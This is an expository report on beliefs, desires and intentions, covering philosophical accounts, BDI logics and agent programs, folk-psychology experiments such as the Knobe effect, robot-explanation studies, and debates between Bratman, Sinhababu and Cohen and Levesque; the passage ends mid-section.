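# Belief, desire and intention: from everyday categories to agent architectures

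## What are beliefs, desires and intentions, and what is an agent architecture?

Beliefs, desires and intentions are three kinds of mental state that people mention when they explain what someone is doing or predict what she will do next. Since the mid-1980s, computer scientists have also used these words, abbreviated to BDI, to name parts of artificial agents, which are programs and robots that sense their surroundings and act on them. A designer who uses these names must still decide what each part contains and how the parts make the agent act, and much of the subject's difficulty lies in those decisions.

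### The everyday words

To believe something, in the sense philosophers use, is to take it to be true. The word doesn't carry the doubt that "I believe so" often signals in ordinary English, or the faith that "I believe in it" signals. In the philosophical usage, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) follows, people believe that they have heads and that there is a coffee mug on the desk, even when they are not thinking about these things.

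To desire something is to want it to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who desires tea. She will typically make herself a cup, feel the urge for one until she does, and find her thoughts drifting back to tea. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects makes her state a desire. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. This definition of desire relies on belief, and when philosophers try to define belief by behaviour, they have to rely on desire. Someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry.

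An intention is a goal or course of action to which someone has committed herself. It can exist before any action does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of a person who intends to write a book review but has not yet opened the book. "Intention" can also refer to the aim with which someone acts (she is typing in order to write an introduction) or to doing something on purpose. Agent designers have mostly borrowed the first, forward-looking use, since a program can hold a state that exists before the action. An intention is also more than the strongest desire of the moment because it involves a commitment, and the philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory on that difference.

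Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires, intentions and similar states. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walked to the fridge because she thought there was beer in it and she wanted one. Similarly, if Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at the party, his friends predict that he will stay at home.

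Now suppose that Sydney's fridge is empty. Her belief is false and has to change. Her desire for a beer is unsatisfied but not mistaken; if anything has to change, it is the contents of the fridge. Philosophers call this contrast direction of fit. A belief should match the world ("mind-to-world"), whereas a desire calls for the world to match it ("world-to-mind"). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* compares beliefs to statements, which are true or false depending on how things already are, and desires to commands, which are satisfied only if what is commanded comes about.

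The metaphor of direction of fit is easier to use than to explain. On one reading, beliefs ought to conform to the world and the world ought to conform to desires. The second half is odd, since it is hard to see why Sydney's desire for a beer means that the world ought to supply one. On a causal reading, the world tends to cause true beliefs, and desires tend to cause the world to become as the person wants it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire reports little sign of a consensus. The causal reading is more useful to an engineer because it describes two pathways she can build, one from sensors to an internal state and one from an internal state to motors. On either reading, an intention has the same direction of fit as a desire, so direction of fit distinguishes beliefs from the other two categories but does not distinguish desires from intentions.

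### What is inside an agent

An agent architecture is the set of components that store, change and use information in an agent, together with the connections between them. In a battery-powered robot that carries mail around an office building, the components might include a map of the building, a list of deliveries, a battery monitor, a route finder and a motor controller. The connections matter as much as the components, because a robot whose battery monitor can interrupt the route finder will behave differently from one whose monitor can only light a lamp.

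A design specification describes an architecture precisely enough for someone to build it. A diagram of three boxes marked "beliefs", "desires" and "intentions", with arrows between them, is not nearly precise enough. Two teams could each build a robot that fits the diagram, but one robot could abandon its round at the first dip in voltage while the other kept going until its battery ran out in a corridor.

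In this report, a stored state is an item of information that persists in an agent and can be used later, such as the entry "parcel for room 214" in the delivery list. People seem to have something similar. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, Ben wants a new pair of skates for two or three months but hardly thinks about them for most of that time. Philosophers call such a desire "standing", and they call it "occurrent" while it plays some part in his thoughts, feelings or actions. They make the same distinction for beliefs, and those who think of beliefs as representations in the mind say that a standing belief is in storage until something calls it up.

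A control state is defined by what it would make the agent do, internally or externally, under various conditions. Suppose the mail robot has a low-power mode in which it would turn down new deliveries, slow down on long corridors, and head for the charger if the charger were close. On a quiet afternoon the robot may do none of these things and still be in low-power mode, because the mode is defined by what the robot would do if those conditions arose.

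Many states are both stored states and control states, but a state can be one without being the other. A log that the robot keeps for its technicians, and that none of its own components ever reads, is a stored state that does not affect what the robot does. A bumper switch that stays down and cuts the motors is a control state, though few people would describe it as information in memory. Rao and Georgeff (1995) argue in *BDI Agents* that an agent could work out its objectives afresh at each moment instead of storing them, but that it must keep what it has learned about the world because a single act of sensing never reveals the whole environment. Some control states, then, supply information and others drive the agent to change something, and this difference is the root of the idea that a machine might have belief-like and desire-like states.

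### Three things called BDI

The abbreviation BDI refers to a philosophical theory, a family of logics and a family of programs. Agiollo and Omicini (2025) distinguish the three in their survey of the field, *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*. Writers who don't distinguish them cause a good deal of confusion.

The philosophical theory is Bratman's account of practical reasoning, or reasoning about what to do. It treats human beings as creatures that make plans and stick to them, and people can state or dispute it without a computer.

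The BDI logics are formal languages for describing what an agent believes, desires and intends, and for proving what follows from the description. In Rao and Georgeff's version, a possible world is a tree whose branches are the courses of action open to the agent. Several such trees together represent uncertainty about the environment. If the mail robot has no information about whether the lift is working, the lift works in one tree but not in another, and each tree has a branch for waiting at the lift and a branch for taking the ramp. At every moment the logic assigns the agent three sets of worlds: those it believes possible, those it desires to bring about and those it intends to bring about. The agent believes a proposition if it is true in every world in the first set, and the rules for desire and intention have the same form.

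These logics form a family because the three sets can be related in different ways. Rao and Georgeff count twelve combinations. Under a condition called strong realism, an agent that desires to achieve something must believe that it is an option. Weak realism requires only that the agent not believe failure is inevitable. A robot unsure whether any route leads to the third floor can therefore desire to deliver a letter there under weak realism but not under strong realism. Rao and Georgeff see no need for one correct set of axioms, since people may want to model different agents for different purposes. The number of basic attitudes also varies. The online survey page *Rao and Georgeff* contrasts Cohen and Levesque's earlier logic, which starts with beliefs and goals and defines intention in terms of them, with Rao and Georgeff's, which takes beliefs, desires and intentions as basic.

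BDI programs are software whose main data structures are named after the three categories or close equivalents, such as "goals" for desires. A well-known early example is the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), a programming environment for applications that must run in changing environments. Engineers have used BDI programs to diagnose faults on the space shuttle and to control factory processes. The data structures can be very simple. In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency* (Georgeff, Pell and colleagues), the record of a panel discussion, Michael Georgeff remarks that a belief may be just the value of a variable or a row in a database, and that an intention may be a running process that the system can interrupt. He adds that he has left out how the agent controls and manages these components, which is crucial to how it copes with change.

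Martha Pollack, who had worked with Bratman on turning his theory into an architecture, points out in the same discussion that the designer of a PRS application decides how beliefs, desires and intentions affect its reasoning, and need not follow Bratman's theory. A program can therefore have BDI data structures but behave in ways that depart from the theory.

A claim about one kind of BDI can easily be wrong about another, as the question of whether desires may conflict shows. People often want incompatible things. Agiollo and Omicini accordingly say that an agent's intentions must be consistent but its desires need not be. Rao and Georgeff also allow incompatible desires when they informally describe the components of a system. However, the axioms they adopt for their logic require an agent's desires to be consistent, and require the agent to desire everything that follows logically from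 what it desires. These are normal idealisations in a logic, but they do not describe a program with six entries in a goal list, two of which may clash, and they describe a person even less well. A reader who learns that "BDI agents have consistent desires" therefore has to ask which kind of BDI the writer meant.

### The onlooker and the engineer

Halfway through its round, a mail robot leaves its route and drives to a charger. Someone watching explains, "It went to the charger because it wanted power, believed the charger was free, and still intended to deliver the mail."

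This is a good everyday explanation. A colleague who hears it will expect the robot to resume its round once the battery is full, and will probably be right. The onlooker has taken what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. She treats the robot as a rational agent, considers what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expects it to act accordingly. She doesn't need to know how it works inside. An engineer who explains the same detour by a battery monitor and the routine it starts has taken the design stance, which predicts or explains a system by how it is built and what its parts are for. The two stances are compatible here, and both may predict the detour. Whether success with the intentional stance is enough to make it true that the robot has beliefs is a separate dispute.

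An engineer who had only the onlooker's sentence to go on could not build the robot. She would be missing at least four things.

- She would not know where the information about the charger is. The robot might keep a table of which chargers are in use, or the charger might broadcast a signal that the robot picks up when it needs to. Or there may be no such information anywhere, and the robot simply drives over and queues if it finds the place taken.
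- Nor would she know what triggered the want. A fixed threshold would do it (say, a fifth of the charge remaining), and so would a timer. A more elaborate robot could estimate the power that the rest of the round requires and compare it with what is left.
- Something made charging win over the delivery, and the sentence is silent on what. Perhaps charging always takes priority. Perhaps the robot compared two numbers, or a closed door had blocked the delivery anyway and charging had no rival.
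- The delivery has to survive the detour. The robot may have kept an entry for it in a list of unfinished jobs. It may equally have kept nothing, and have a weight sensor under the tray that starts a delivery whenever there is mail on board and the battery is full.

From the desk, the robot with the list and the one with the weight sensor look alike, and "still intended to deliver the mail" describes both equally well. Their behavior differs if someone takes the mail out of the tray during charging. The robot with the weight sensor then stays where it is, while the one with the list sets off to finish its round with nothing to deliver, unless its designer has also given it a way to detect that the mail is gone.

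## How do people use these words to explain behaviour?

The onlooker who watched the mail robot drive to its charger easily chose between "wanted", "believed" and "intended". Most English speakers would have chosen the same words, though few could state the rules they follow. Psychologists look for these rules by giving people short stories, changing a detail and recording which words people then accept.

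### Acting intentionally

In 1997 the psychologist Bertram Malle and the philosopher Joshua Knobe published a series of such studies on the word "intentionally", which Malle and Nelson (2003) later described for legal readers in *Judging Mens Rea*. In the first study, participants read descriptions of 20 behaviours and rated each from 0 ("not at all" intentional) to 7 ("completely"). About half first read a definition of "intentional" as meaning that the person had a reason for what she did and chose to do it. The ratings of any two participants correlated at 0.64 on average, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The definition made no difference to how well people agreed, so they apparently already shared a concept of intentional action.

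Malle and Nelson also give an inter-rater reliability of 0.99. This figure measures how stable the group's average is, and it rises with the number of raters, so the 0.64 is the better guide to how far two individuals agree. *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality* reports two replications, with 46 and 817 participants, for which the researchers registered their plans in advance. Both supported the original findings, and agreement was high whether people judged from the viewpoint of the person acting or of an observer.

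Malle and Knobe then asked 159 undergraduates what it means to say that somebody did something intentionally. Twenty offered only synonyms, such as "on purpose". Among the others, 51% mentioned an intention or decision, 39% a belief about the act or its consequences, 27% a desire for some outcome, and 23% awareness of the act while performing it. Nobody mentioned all four, and more than half mentioned just one, so the researchers assembled the four-part definition from partial answers.

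The students had also left out skill, which affects people's judgements. In a story that Malle and Knobe gave to 141 undergraduates, a novice at darts hits the triple 20, a very difficult throw, on his first try and then misses badly on his second. Most readers (77%) agreed that he wanted to hit it both times, but only 16% said that he hit it intentionally the first time. When the novice hit the triple 20 twice in a row, the second hit gave readers evidence of skill, and 55% called the first hit intentional.

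A more careful experiment separated skill from belief and desire. In it, 132 undergraduates read about David, who flips a coin to decide whether he and his friends will go to a movie. The versions differed in whether David wanted to see the movie, whether he had heard that tails meant going, and whether he had learned to make a coin land as he liked. When he had both the desire and the belief, 81% said that he tried to make the coin land on tails, compared with 21% when he had only the desire and 31% when he had only the belief. When he had the desire and the belief but no skill, only 3% said that he made it land on tails *intentionally*, compared with 76% when he also had the skill.

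Malle and Knobe concluded that people call an action intentional under five conditions:

- The agent desires some outcome.
- She believes that the action will lead to it.
- She therefore forms an intention to perform the action.
- She has the skill to perform it.
- She is aware of what she is doing while she does it.

In ordinary speech, therefore, having an intention differs from acting intentionally. The dart player has an intention on every throw, however badly he plays. Malle and Nelson say the conditions are necessary for acting intentionally, which fits the coin results better than the dart results, where about one reader in six did not require skill.

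People tend to explain intentional behaviour with reasons and unintentional behaviour with mere causes. *People's Folk Theory of Behavior* (Malle, 1997) reports an experiment in which one group of students rated how intentional 20 behaviours were and another group explained them. Coders then separated explanations that gave the agent's reasons for deciding to act, mostly beliefs and desires, from those that gave mere causes. The first group's ratings predicted almost perfectly whether the second group would give reasons or causes (a correlation of 0.93). The type of explanation also affected whether people judged a behaviour intentional. "Anne drove above the speed limit" could describe deliberate or careless speeding. Readers judged the speeding intentional when the sentence came with a reason and unintentional when it came with a cause.

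People can give a reason without using a verb like "want" or "think". Someone who says Anne waters her plants twice a day "so they grow faster" is giving her desire, while someone who says "because they'll grow faster" is giving her belief. Malle adds that an observer can usually work out a desire from the action, whereas the beliefs behind it often concern circumstances and alternatives known only to the person who acted. Anyone who sees Anne with a watering can will guess that she wants healthy plants, but it is harder to guess why she waters them twice a day.

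### Wanting and intending

Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, ask how people tell a desire from an intention. In their example, Brian talks to his friends about marriage, writes about it in his diary and glows when the subject comes up. His girlfriend Lisa wonders whether he merely wishes to propose or has decided to. Malle and Knobe argue that people judge by what the state is about, where it comes in the person's reasoning, and how committed that person is.

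To test this, they gave college students sentences with the verb missing and asked them to choose the most suitable verb from a list. "Want", "hope" and, in some lists, "need" counted as desire verbs, and "intend", "plan" and "decide" as intention verbs.

| What the sentences vary | Sentence | Desire verb | Intention verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose action it is | "I am serious: I ___ you to be back by midnight!" | 94% | 6% |
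| | "I am serious: I ___ to be back by midnight!" | 18% | 82% |
| Place in reasoning | "Beth ___ to buy high-risk stock, but she was afraid …" | 71% | 30% |
| | (Beth needs money fast) "… so she ___ to buy high-risk stock." | 11% | 89% |
| Commitment | "I know she ___ to move to Europe some day; it's been her childhood dream." | 85% | 15% |
| | "I know she ___ to move to Europe next year." | 59% | 41% |
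| | "I know she ___ to move to Europe; she's already given notice." | 16% | 84% |

People can want almost anything, including world peace, a lot of money or somebody else's return by midnight, but they intend only their own actions or things they directly control by acting, such as being at a party tonight. Malle and Knobe found the same pattern in a database of news texts, where the content of intention verbs concerned the agent herself in 98% of cases, compared with 63% for desire verbs. They regard exceptions such as "I intend to be the next president" as rare, loose uses that roughly mean the speaker badly wants the job and will try everything to get it. Part of the effect in the test sentences is surely grammatical, since "I decide you to be back" is not English. Malle and Knobe would reply that the grammar reflects the difference between the concepts.

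Beth's case depends on the order of her reasoning. She still has to weigh her wish to buy the stock, whereas the purchase that follows "so" is the result of that weighing. On Malle and Knobe's account, a person who wants to climb a mountain on Saturday first considers whether she is able to and whether she would rather do something else, and only then forms the intention. Their news texts support this account better for intention than for desire. Of 42 intention verbs that came with an explicit sign of reasoning, 38 referred to its result. Only 15 desire verbs came with such a sign, and nine of those referred to a starting point, which is too few to show much.

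Malle and Knobe use "commitment" to mean that the person has settled the matter. Someone who has chosen the hamburger over the pizza doesn't start deliberating again when the waiter arrives. Observers can't see commitment directly, so they look for signs of it, such as money already spent, other opportunities passed up, or a public announcement that would make backing out embarrassing. Giving notice at work is one such sign, and it led most students to choose an intention verb in the last of the Europe sentences. The comparison doesn't isolate commitment, though, because the sentence that 55% of the students completed with "hope" also makes the move sound remote, with the phrases "some day" and "childhood dream".

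Malle and Knobe suggest that observers speak of an intention only when they see all three features, and otherwise speak of a desire. The experiments mostly varied one feature at a time, so they show that each feature matters but not that people work through a checklist.

The distinction between desire and intention also affects what counts as irrational. A woman who wants to attend a talk at three o'clock and also wants to go running then isn't being irrational, but she is if she *intends* to do both, knowing that she can't. Malle and Knobe hypothesize that people ordinarily judge this way, and Bratman's philosophical theory makes a similar demand for consistency. Rao and Georgeff's logic departs from ordinary usage by requiring desires to be consistent.

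### The chairman and the environment

The five conditions imply that nobody brings about a side effect intentionally without trying to. Malle and Knobe drew this conclusion in 1997, but in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) called it too hasty, citing two small experiments in a Manhattan park.

Joshua Knobe gave 78 people one of two stories. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new program will raise profits. The program will also harm the environment in one story and help it in the other. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming (or helping) the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, and the predicted side effect occurs. Of those who read about the harm, 82% said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who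 read about the benefit said that he had helped it intentionally.

Knobe repeated the experiment with 42 people and a military story, in case the result depended on something special about companies and pollution. A lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill sends soldiers into the line of fire or, in the other version, out of it. 77% of people said he intentionally put the soldiers in the line of fire, while 30% said he intentionally took them out of it. Across both experiments, people gave the agent a lot of blame for the harm (4.8 on a scale from 0 to 6) but little praise for the help (1.4).

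The asymmetry, now known as the Knobe effect, has held up well. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) gave a German version of the chairman story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany, so the result does not depend on visitors to one park being typical. In the harm version, 90.5% said the chairman harmed intentionally, while 7.5% said he helped intentionally in the help version. This gap of 83 percentage points is larger than in nearly all earlier studies. It was about 20 points smaller among first-generation immigrants than among native Germans, and about 11 points larger among people in managerial positions. Personality traits did not affect it. The researchers call these group comparisons exploratory and did not correct for how many they made.

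The cause of the effect is much less certain. Feltz, in *The Knobe Effect*, sorts the explanations by whether they appeal to our concept of intentional action. Knobe's own explanation does, since he thinks that moral considerations help to determine when people apply the concept. In 2003 he suggested that the root might be that we are readier to blame than to praise. The philosophers Frederick Adams and Annie Steadman accept, as Knobe acknowledges in a reply to them, that people talk this way, but they doubt that the talk reveals the concept. Respondents may, for example, have further beliefs about the chairman's attitudes, or may worry that "not intentionally" would sound like an excuse for him. There is also disagreement about whether the respondents are making a mistake, perhaps because disapproval of the chairman distorts their view of his mind.

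The German data don't show which of these explanations is right. Among people who read the harm version, those who said "intentionally" blamed the chairman more (5.3 on a scale from 1 to 6) than those who did not (3.7). But people might call the harm intentional because they blame him, or blame him because they think the harm was intentional. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues infer from the group differences that there is almost certainly no single true explanation. This seems too strong, because a single psychological process could easily produce a larger effect in people who take environmental harm more seriously.

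The effect also raises doubts about the five conditions. In *The Moral Dimension of Intentionality Judgments*, Malle discusses Knobe's further claim that people overlook an agent's lack of skill when an action has moral consequences. If Knobe is right, people don't apply the conditions consistently, and Malle considers whether they even have a unified concept of intentionality.

In *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action*, Knobe and Burra (2006) report that people apply the word "intention" according to what they think is going on in the agent's mind, but that moral judgement enters when they decide whether she acted "intentionally". This gives some support to using "intention" for a component of a machine, but "intentionally" would be a poor name for one. The chairman, as described, has the same goal, the same confidence in the forecast and the same indifference to the environment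 in both stories, so an engineer working from those descriptions would build the same machine for each.

### Explaining what a robot did

People asked directly whether a robot has beliefs may start to philosophise, so researchers can instead ask them to explain what the robot did and study their wording. *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (de Graaf and Malle, 2019) takes this approach, and its title states the conclusion. Such explanations can give reasons or causes. "It went to the charger because it thought the charger was free" gives a reason and uses the verb "thought" to mark it as a belief. "Because the charger was free" most naturally gives the same reason without the verb. "Because its battery was low" is harder to classify, since the speaker may mean that the robot took its low battery into account, which would be a reason, or only that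 the low voltage tripped a switch, which would be a cause.

A robot that runs a BDI program can also explain its behaviour, because other software can turn the contents of its beliefs and goals into sentences. Winikoff et al. (2022), in *Why Bad Coffee?*, argue that such explanations should use the concepts with which people explain their own behaviour, since users already know them. Following work in the social sciences, they add "valuings" to beliefs and desires. Valuings express what the agent likes or dislikes, or which of two options it prefers. The paper sets out a formal framework for building explanations from these three categories and implements an algorithm that does so.

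The mail robot shows why beliefs and desires alone may not be enough. It wanted power and believed that the charger was free, but it also wanted to deliver the mail. A colleague who asks why it didn't finish the round first needs an answer like "it prefers a safe margin of charge to a prompt delivery". The onlooker's sentence left out this valuing, so it didn't explain which consideration outweighed the other.

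Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, studied when a household robot should explain its actions and what it should say. In their main example, a user tells the robot to put the used cups from the table into the dishwasher. The cups are nearer, but the robot goes to the dishwasher first and opens it. The researchers described six scenarios like this to 33 volunteers from academic institutions, each of whom responded to at least three. The volunteers rated how surprised they were, said whether they would like an explanation, and scored six candidate explanations from 1 (not useful at all) to 5 (very useful).

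Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale roughly tripled the odds that a volunteer wanted an explanation (an odds ratio of 3.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 5.6). The analysis covers 120 answers from far fewer people, so that interval is probably too narrow unless the model allowed for repeated answers. The usefulness scores differed sharply:

| What the explanation contained | Mean score |
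|---|---|
| The key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key circumstances and a redundant further action | 4.06 |
| An extensive account of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| An extensive account of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| The high-level goal alone | 1.59 |
| The action alone | 1.53 |

A goal can be a good explanation of an action, as when we say Sydney walked to the fridge "because she wanted a beer". The goal probably scored low here because the user in the kitchen gave the order herself and already knows what the robot is trying to achieve. She doesn't know that the dishwasher door is shut and that the robot can't open it with its hands full. This fits Malle's observation that desires are easy to infer from an action, while the relevant beliefs are often hidden from the observer.

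Wang and colleagues built their findings into a program. For each action, it keeps a set of actions that the user would expect to come next. If the robot's next action isn't in the set, the robot explains it and adds it to the set, so that it won't explain the same sequence twice. To compose the explanation, the program collects the conditions that led the robot to adopt its current plan and any larger plans that contain it. It then lists the coming steps up to the first one that will change any of those conditions. In the kitchen, the robot would say that the door is closed and that it is going over to open it. The researchers ran this program in a simulated household. Their survey used a still picture and written scenarios, so it is only weak evidence about what people want from a real robot, and it doesn't show how people explain a chatbot's answers.

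A user can accept the robot's explanation without having a view on whether the robot really has beliefs. Datteri (2025) points out that, on Dennett's account, two people who ascribe the same mental states to a robot will predict the same behaviour even if only one of them thinks the states exist. Datteri (2026) adds that they do need to share the assumption that the states will influence behaviour rationally. A pedestrian who credits a self-driving car with a desire not to hurt her will step into the road only if she also expects the car to act on that desire.

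In their experiments on human behaviour, Malle and Knobe asked how people use the concepts of desire and intention, and deliberately set aside what desires and intentions ultimately are. Their participants judged from a few lines of text. The story of David and his coin contains nothing about his brain, so the answers can show which facts people treat as relevant to trying or to acting intentionally, but not what happens inside someone who tries.

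## What does intention add to belief and desire?

The explanation of Sydney's walk to the fridge mentioned a belief and a desire but no intention, and it seemed complete. The belief-desire model of action generalizes this explanation. A person acts because she desires some outcome and believes that the action will make it more likely, and this pair both causes the action and makes sense of it. When several such pairs favour different actions, the strongest prevails. The model doesn't need intention as a third state, because saying that she acted with an intention only means saying which belief and desire moved her.

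Donald Davidson gave the belief-desire model its best-known modern form in 1963 but later saw a difficulty with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his early account could not easily accommodate "pure intending", in which someone intends to do something but has not yet taken any step towards it, so there is no action for a belief and a desire to have caused. Michael Bratman made such cases central in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), where he argued that an intention for the future is a distinct state with functions that beliefs and desires do not perform.

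### Bratman's planning theory

One of Bratman's examples is a trip to a library called Tanner. Suppose a student wants to go there at noon more than she wants to do anything else then. She may still be seriously considering a concert and keep deliberating when noon comes, so her strongest desire doesn't guarantee that she sets off. If she *intends* to go, she has settled the question, so she no longer weighs the concert, and at noon she goes unless something prevents her. In Bratman's terms, a desire is only a potential influence on conduct, whereas an intention controls it.

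The intention also creates a problem for her, because she now has to find a way of getting there. She looks up the buses and forms a more specific intention to catch a particular one. Bratman thinks of plans as intentions that start out incomplete and become more specific in this way. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, illustrate the process with a man who decides in autumn to visit Paris in the spring. At first he has no date, ticket or hotel. Over the following months he chooses a weekend, then the train over the plane, then the seven o'clock train over the nine o'clock. Someone who merely wishes to see Paris can leave all of this open for ever without reasoning badly.

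Intentions also rule out options. Once the student has decided to be at Tanner at noon, she can't consistently accept an invitation to lunch across town. This reflects Bratman's requirement that, other things being equal, a person should be able to do everything she intends in a world where her beliefs are true. However, a new intention can change the beliefs it conflicts with. If the student expects to spend the evening at home, going out to dinner is incompatible with that belief, but she can still accept a dinner invitation, because she would then stop believing that she'll be at home.

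Finally, people tend not to reconsider an intention once they have formed it. The student doesn't reconsider hers every time she passes a concert poster, though she would if she heard that the library had closed. According to Meyer and colleagues' summary of the theory, people abandon an intention when they have achieved it, believe they can't achieve it, or give up a further intention that it served.

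All this helps a person with limited time. She can think about the afternoon at breakfast, when she has time, and act on her decision at noon, when she may not. In between, she can ignore any options that conflict with her plan. Other people and her own later self can also rely on her being at the library. But she will sometimes stick to a plan that she would have dropped if she had reconsidered it.

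Rao and Georgeff make the same case for machines, using a system that schedules landings at an airport. The wind may change while the system is working out the best landing sequence, and again while the aircraft are flying it. Under decision theory, the system would choose again after each change, but the calculation takes time, during which the wind may shift once more. A conventional program would carry out its first answer regardless. Rao and Georgeff propose that the system store its chosen course of action, which they call its intentions, and reconsider only when something potentially significant has changed. The proposal rests on their strong assumption that the system can recognise a significant change instantly.

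Intention has some benefits that don't depend on limited time. Even someone who could calculate instantly would have to settle on one of two equally good cafés before a friend could meet her there.

### Doing something intentionally without intending it

Bratman used an example about video games to argue against what he called the Simple View, which holds that whatever a person does intentionally, she intended to do.

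An ambidextrous player plays two games at once, one with each hand, trying in each to guide a missile into a target. The games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets. If he hits either one, both games end, and if he is about to hit both at the same moment, both games shut down before he hits either. He knows this, but each target is hard to hit, so he reasonably tries for both to improve his chance of hitting one. He then hits the first target in just the way he was trying to.

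The player surely hit that target intentionally, so on the Simple View he intended to hit it. He was trying equally hard to hit the other target, so by the same reasoning he intended to hit that one too. But he knew that he couldn't hit both, and a person is irrational if her intentions can't all succeed given what she believes. Since the way he plays isn't irrational, Bratman concludes that he didn't intend to hit either target in particular. Hitting the first one was intentional because he wanted to hit it and was trying to, in the course of carrying out some other intention.

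This conclusion conflicts with one of the five conditions that Malle and Knobe drew from ordinary usage, that the person intends to perform the action. A defender of the Simple View can keep that condition by denying that intentions must always be consistent. She might say that the player intends to hit each target, and is entitled to because he isn't confident of hitting either. The example therefore shows that the Simple View is incompatible with a strict demand for consistency. Bratman keeps the demand because it explains how intentions help people plan.

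### Could an intention be a kind of desire?

Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, replies to Bratman that a desire can do all of this work if the right belief accompanies it. On his account, someone intends an outcome if three conditions hold for some way of behaving and some present or future situation:

- She desires the outcome.
- She believes that the situation will arise, and that behaving in this way would then make the outcome more likely.
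- If she came to believe that the situation had arisen, the desire and the belief would cause her to start behaving in this way, without further practical reasoning.

So the student's desire to go to Tanner is an intention if she would simply set off when she saw that it was noon. The third condition excludes the student who would still be thinking about the concert. Sinhababu argues that Bratman's example shows only that a strong desire isn't enough by itself, not that desire and belief together aren't enough. In *The Mechanics and Psychology of Practical Reasoning*, a commentary on Sinhababu's later book, King (2018) asks for more clarity about how intention differs from practical reasoning.

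Sinhababu measures the force of such a pair by multiplying the strength of the desire by the amount that the action would raise the probability of satisfying it. With a desire of strength 10 and an action that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the force is 3. Someone can therefore act with an intention even when success is unlikely. A basketball player who shoots from beyond the halfway line as time runs out intends the ball to go in, although he knows it probably won't. By the same standard, the video-game player intends to hit each target.

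The other roles follow, on this account, from ordinary facts about desire. A desire directs attention to whatever might bring about its object, so the student who wants to be at Tanner starts thinking about buses. That she doesn't keep reconsidering needs no special explanation, Sinhababu says, because people don't keep reconsidering their beliefs either unless something prompts them. (Michael Ridge had proposed adding a desire not to deliberate any further. Sinhababu objects that such a desire would make people watch their own minds for signs of deliberation, which they rarely do.)

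Beliefs about the future explain why one intention excludes another. Sinhababu imagines Mike, who has no desire at eight in the morning to go to Tanner. But Mike believes that by noon he will intend to go, and will go, so he won't make other plans for noon, even though he doesn't yet intend to go. If his belief about what he will do is enough to exclude other plans, such a belief may be enough in ordinary cases too, since people who intend to do something usually believe they will do it.

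Sinhababu also claims to explain better than Bratman why intentions sometimes fail to last. In his example, Susie has decided to leave Robert, who steals from her, and she knows exactly how he will plead. She learns nothing new when he does, but seeing and hearing him strengthens her desire for him, and she changes her mind. If intentions are made of desire, they should be as unstable as the desire is. Bratman can accept this case, since he says only that intentions tend to resist reconsideration, but he would need to explain separately why some resist better than others.

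The reductive account has more trouble with choices between two equally good options. Suppose a woman can stop at either of two bookshops on her way home but not both, and she likes them equally. She picks the one on the north side. From then on she plans her route around it and stops thinking about the other. But her desires are still equal just after she picks, so it is hard to see how a difference in desire could explain what has changed.

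In Sinhababu's example of a near-tie, Tanya changes her mind between vodka and tequila several times on her way to the bar because of tiny fluctuations in her desires. Her intentions and her beliefs about what she will order change with them. This is a plausible description of some choices. The woman with the bookshops seems different, because she could let such fluctuations pass without changing her plan. Sinhababu can say that her belief that she will go to the north shop rules out the other plan, but on his account she infers that belief from knowing what she intends. If she lost the intention whenever her desire dipped, the belief would lose its support and couldn't keep the intention stable.

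The two theories therefore predict different behaviour when a small disturbance favours the option that someone didn't pick. Cheng et al. (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, had people navigate a two-dimensional game with two equally desirable destinations, and compared them with an artificial agent that only maximised the expected satisfaction of its desires. Across four experiments, people showed signs of commitment that the artificial agent lacked. For example, they kept heading for their original destination after an unexpected drift had made it the worse choice.

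The result counts against a simple belief-desire model more clearly than against Sinhababu's. He could reply that heading for a destination keeps a person's attention on it and so strengthens her desire for it. But attention would then provide the stability that Bratman attributed to intention, and an engineer would have to build in that stability either way. Sinhababu limits his claim to humans and accepts that engineers could build an artificial agent whose intentions are not made up of beliefs and desires.

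### Intention as a persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), set out to capture Bratman's roles in a logic that could also serve as a specification for artificial agents. They too define intention in terms of other notions, despite Bratman's argument against reducing it, but they build persistence into the definition. In the slightly simplified form that Meyer and colleagues give, and with only one agent, the definition has three steps:

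AGoal p = Pref(F p) ∧ Bel(¬p)

PGoal p = AGoal p ∧ [AGoal p U (Bel p ∨ Bel(G ¬p))]

Intend p = PGoal p ∧ Bel(F ∃a Happ(a, p))

Here F means "at some time from now on", G "at all times from now on" and U "until". "Happ(a, p)" means that the agent is about to do a and that p will be true afterwards. Let p be "my tooth has a filling". The first line defines an achievement goal, which the patient has if she prefers that her tooth will at some time have a filling and believes that it doesn't have one now. The second line defines a persistent goal as an achievement goal that she keeps until she believes either that she has the filling or that she never will. The third line defines an intention to get the filling as this persistent goal together with the belief that at some time she will do something that results in the filling.

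Cohen and Levesque's original version has an extra clause that lets an agent drop the goal for another reason. Meyer and colleagues explain the need for it with the example of a student who has forgotten his key and plans to climb the wall of his dormitory. When someone opens the door, he drops the plan, although he has not climbed the wall and still could.

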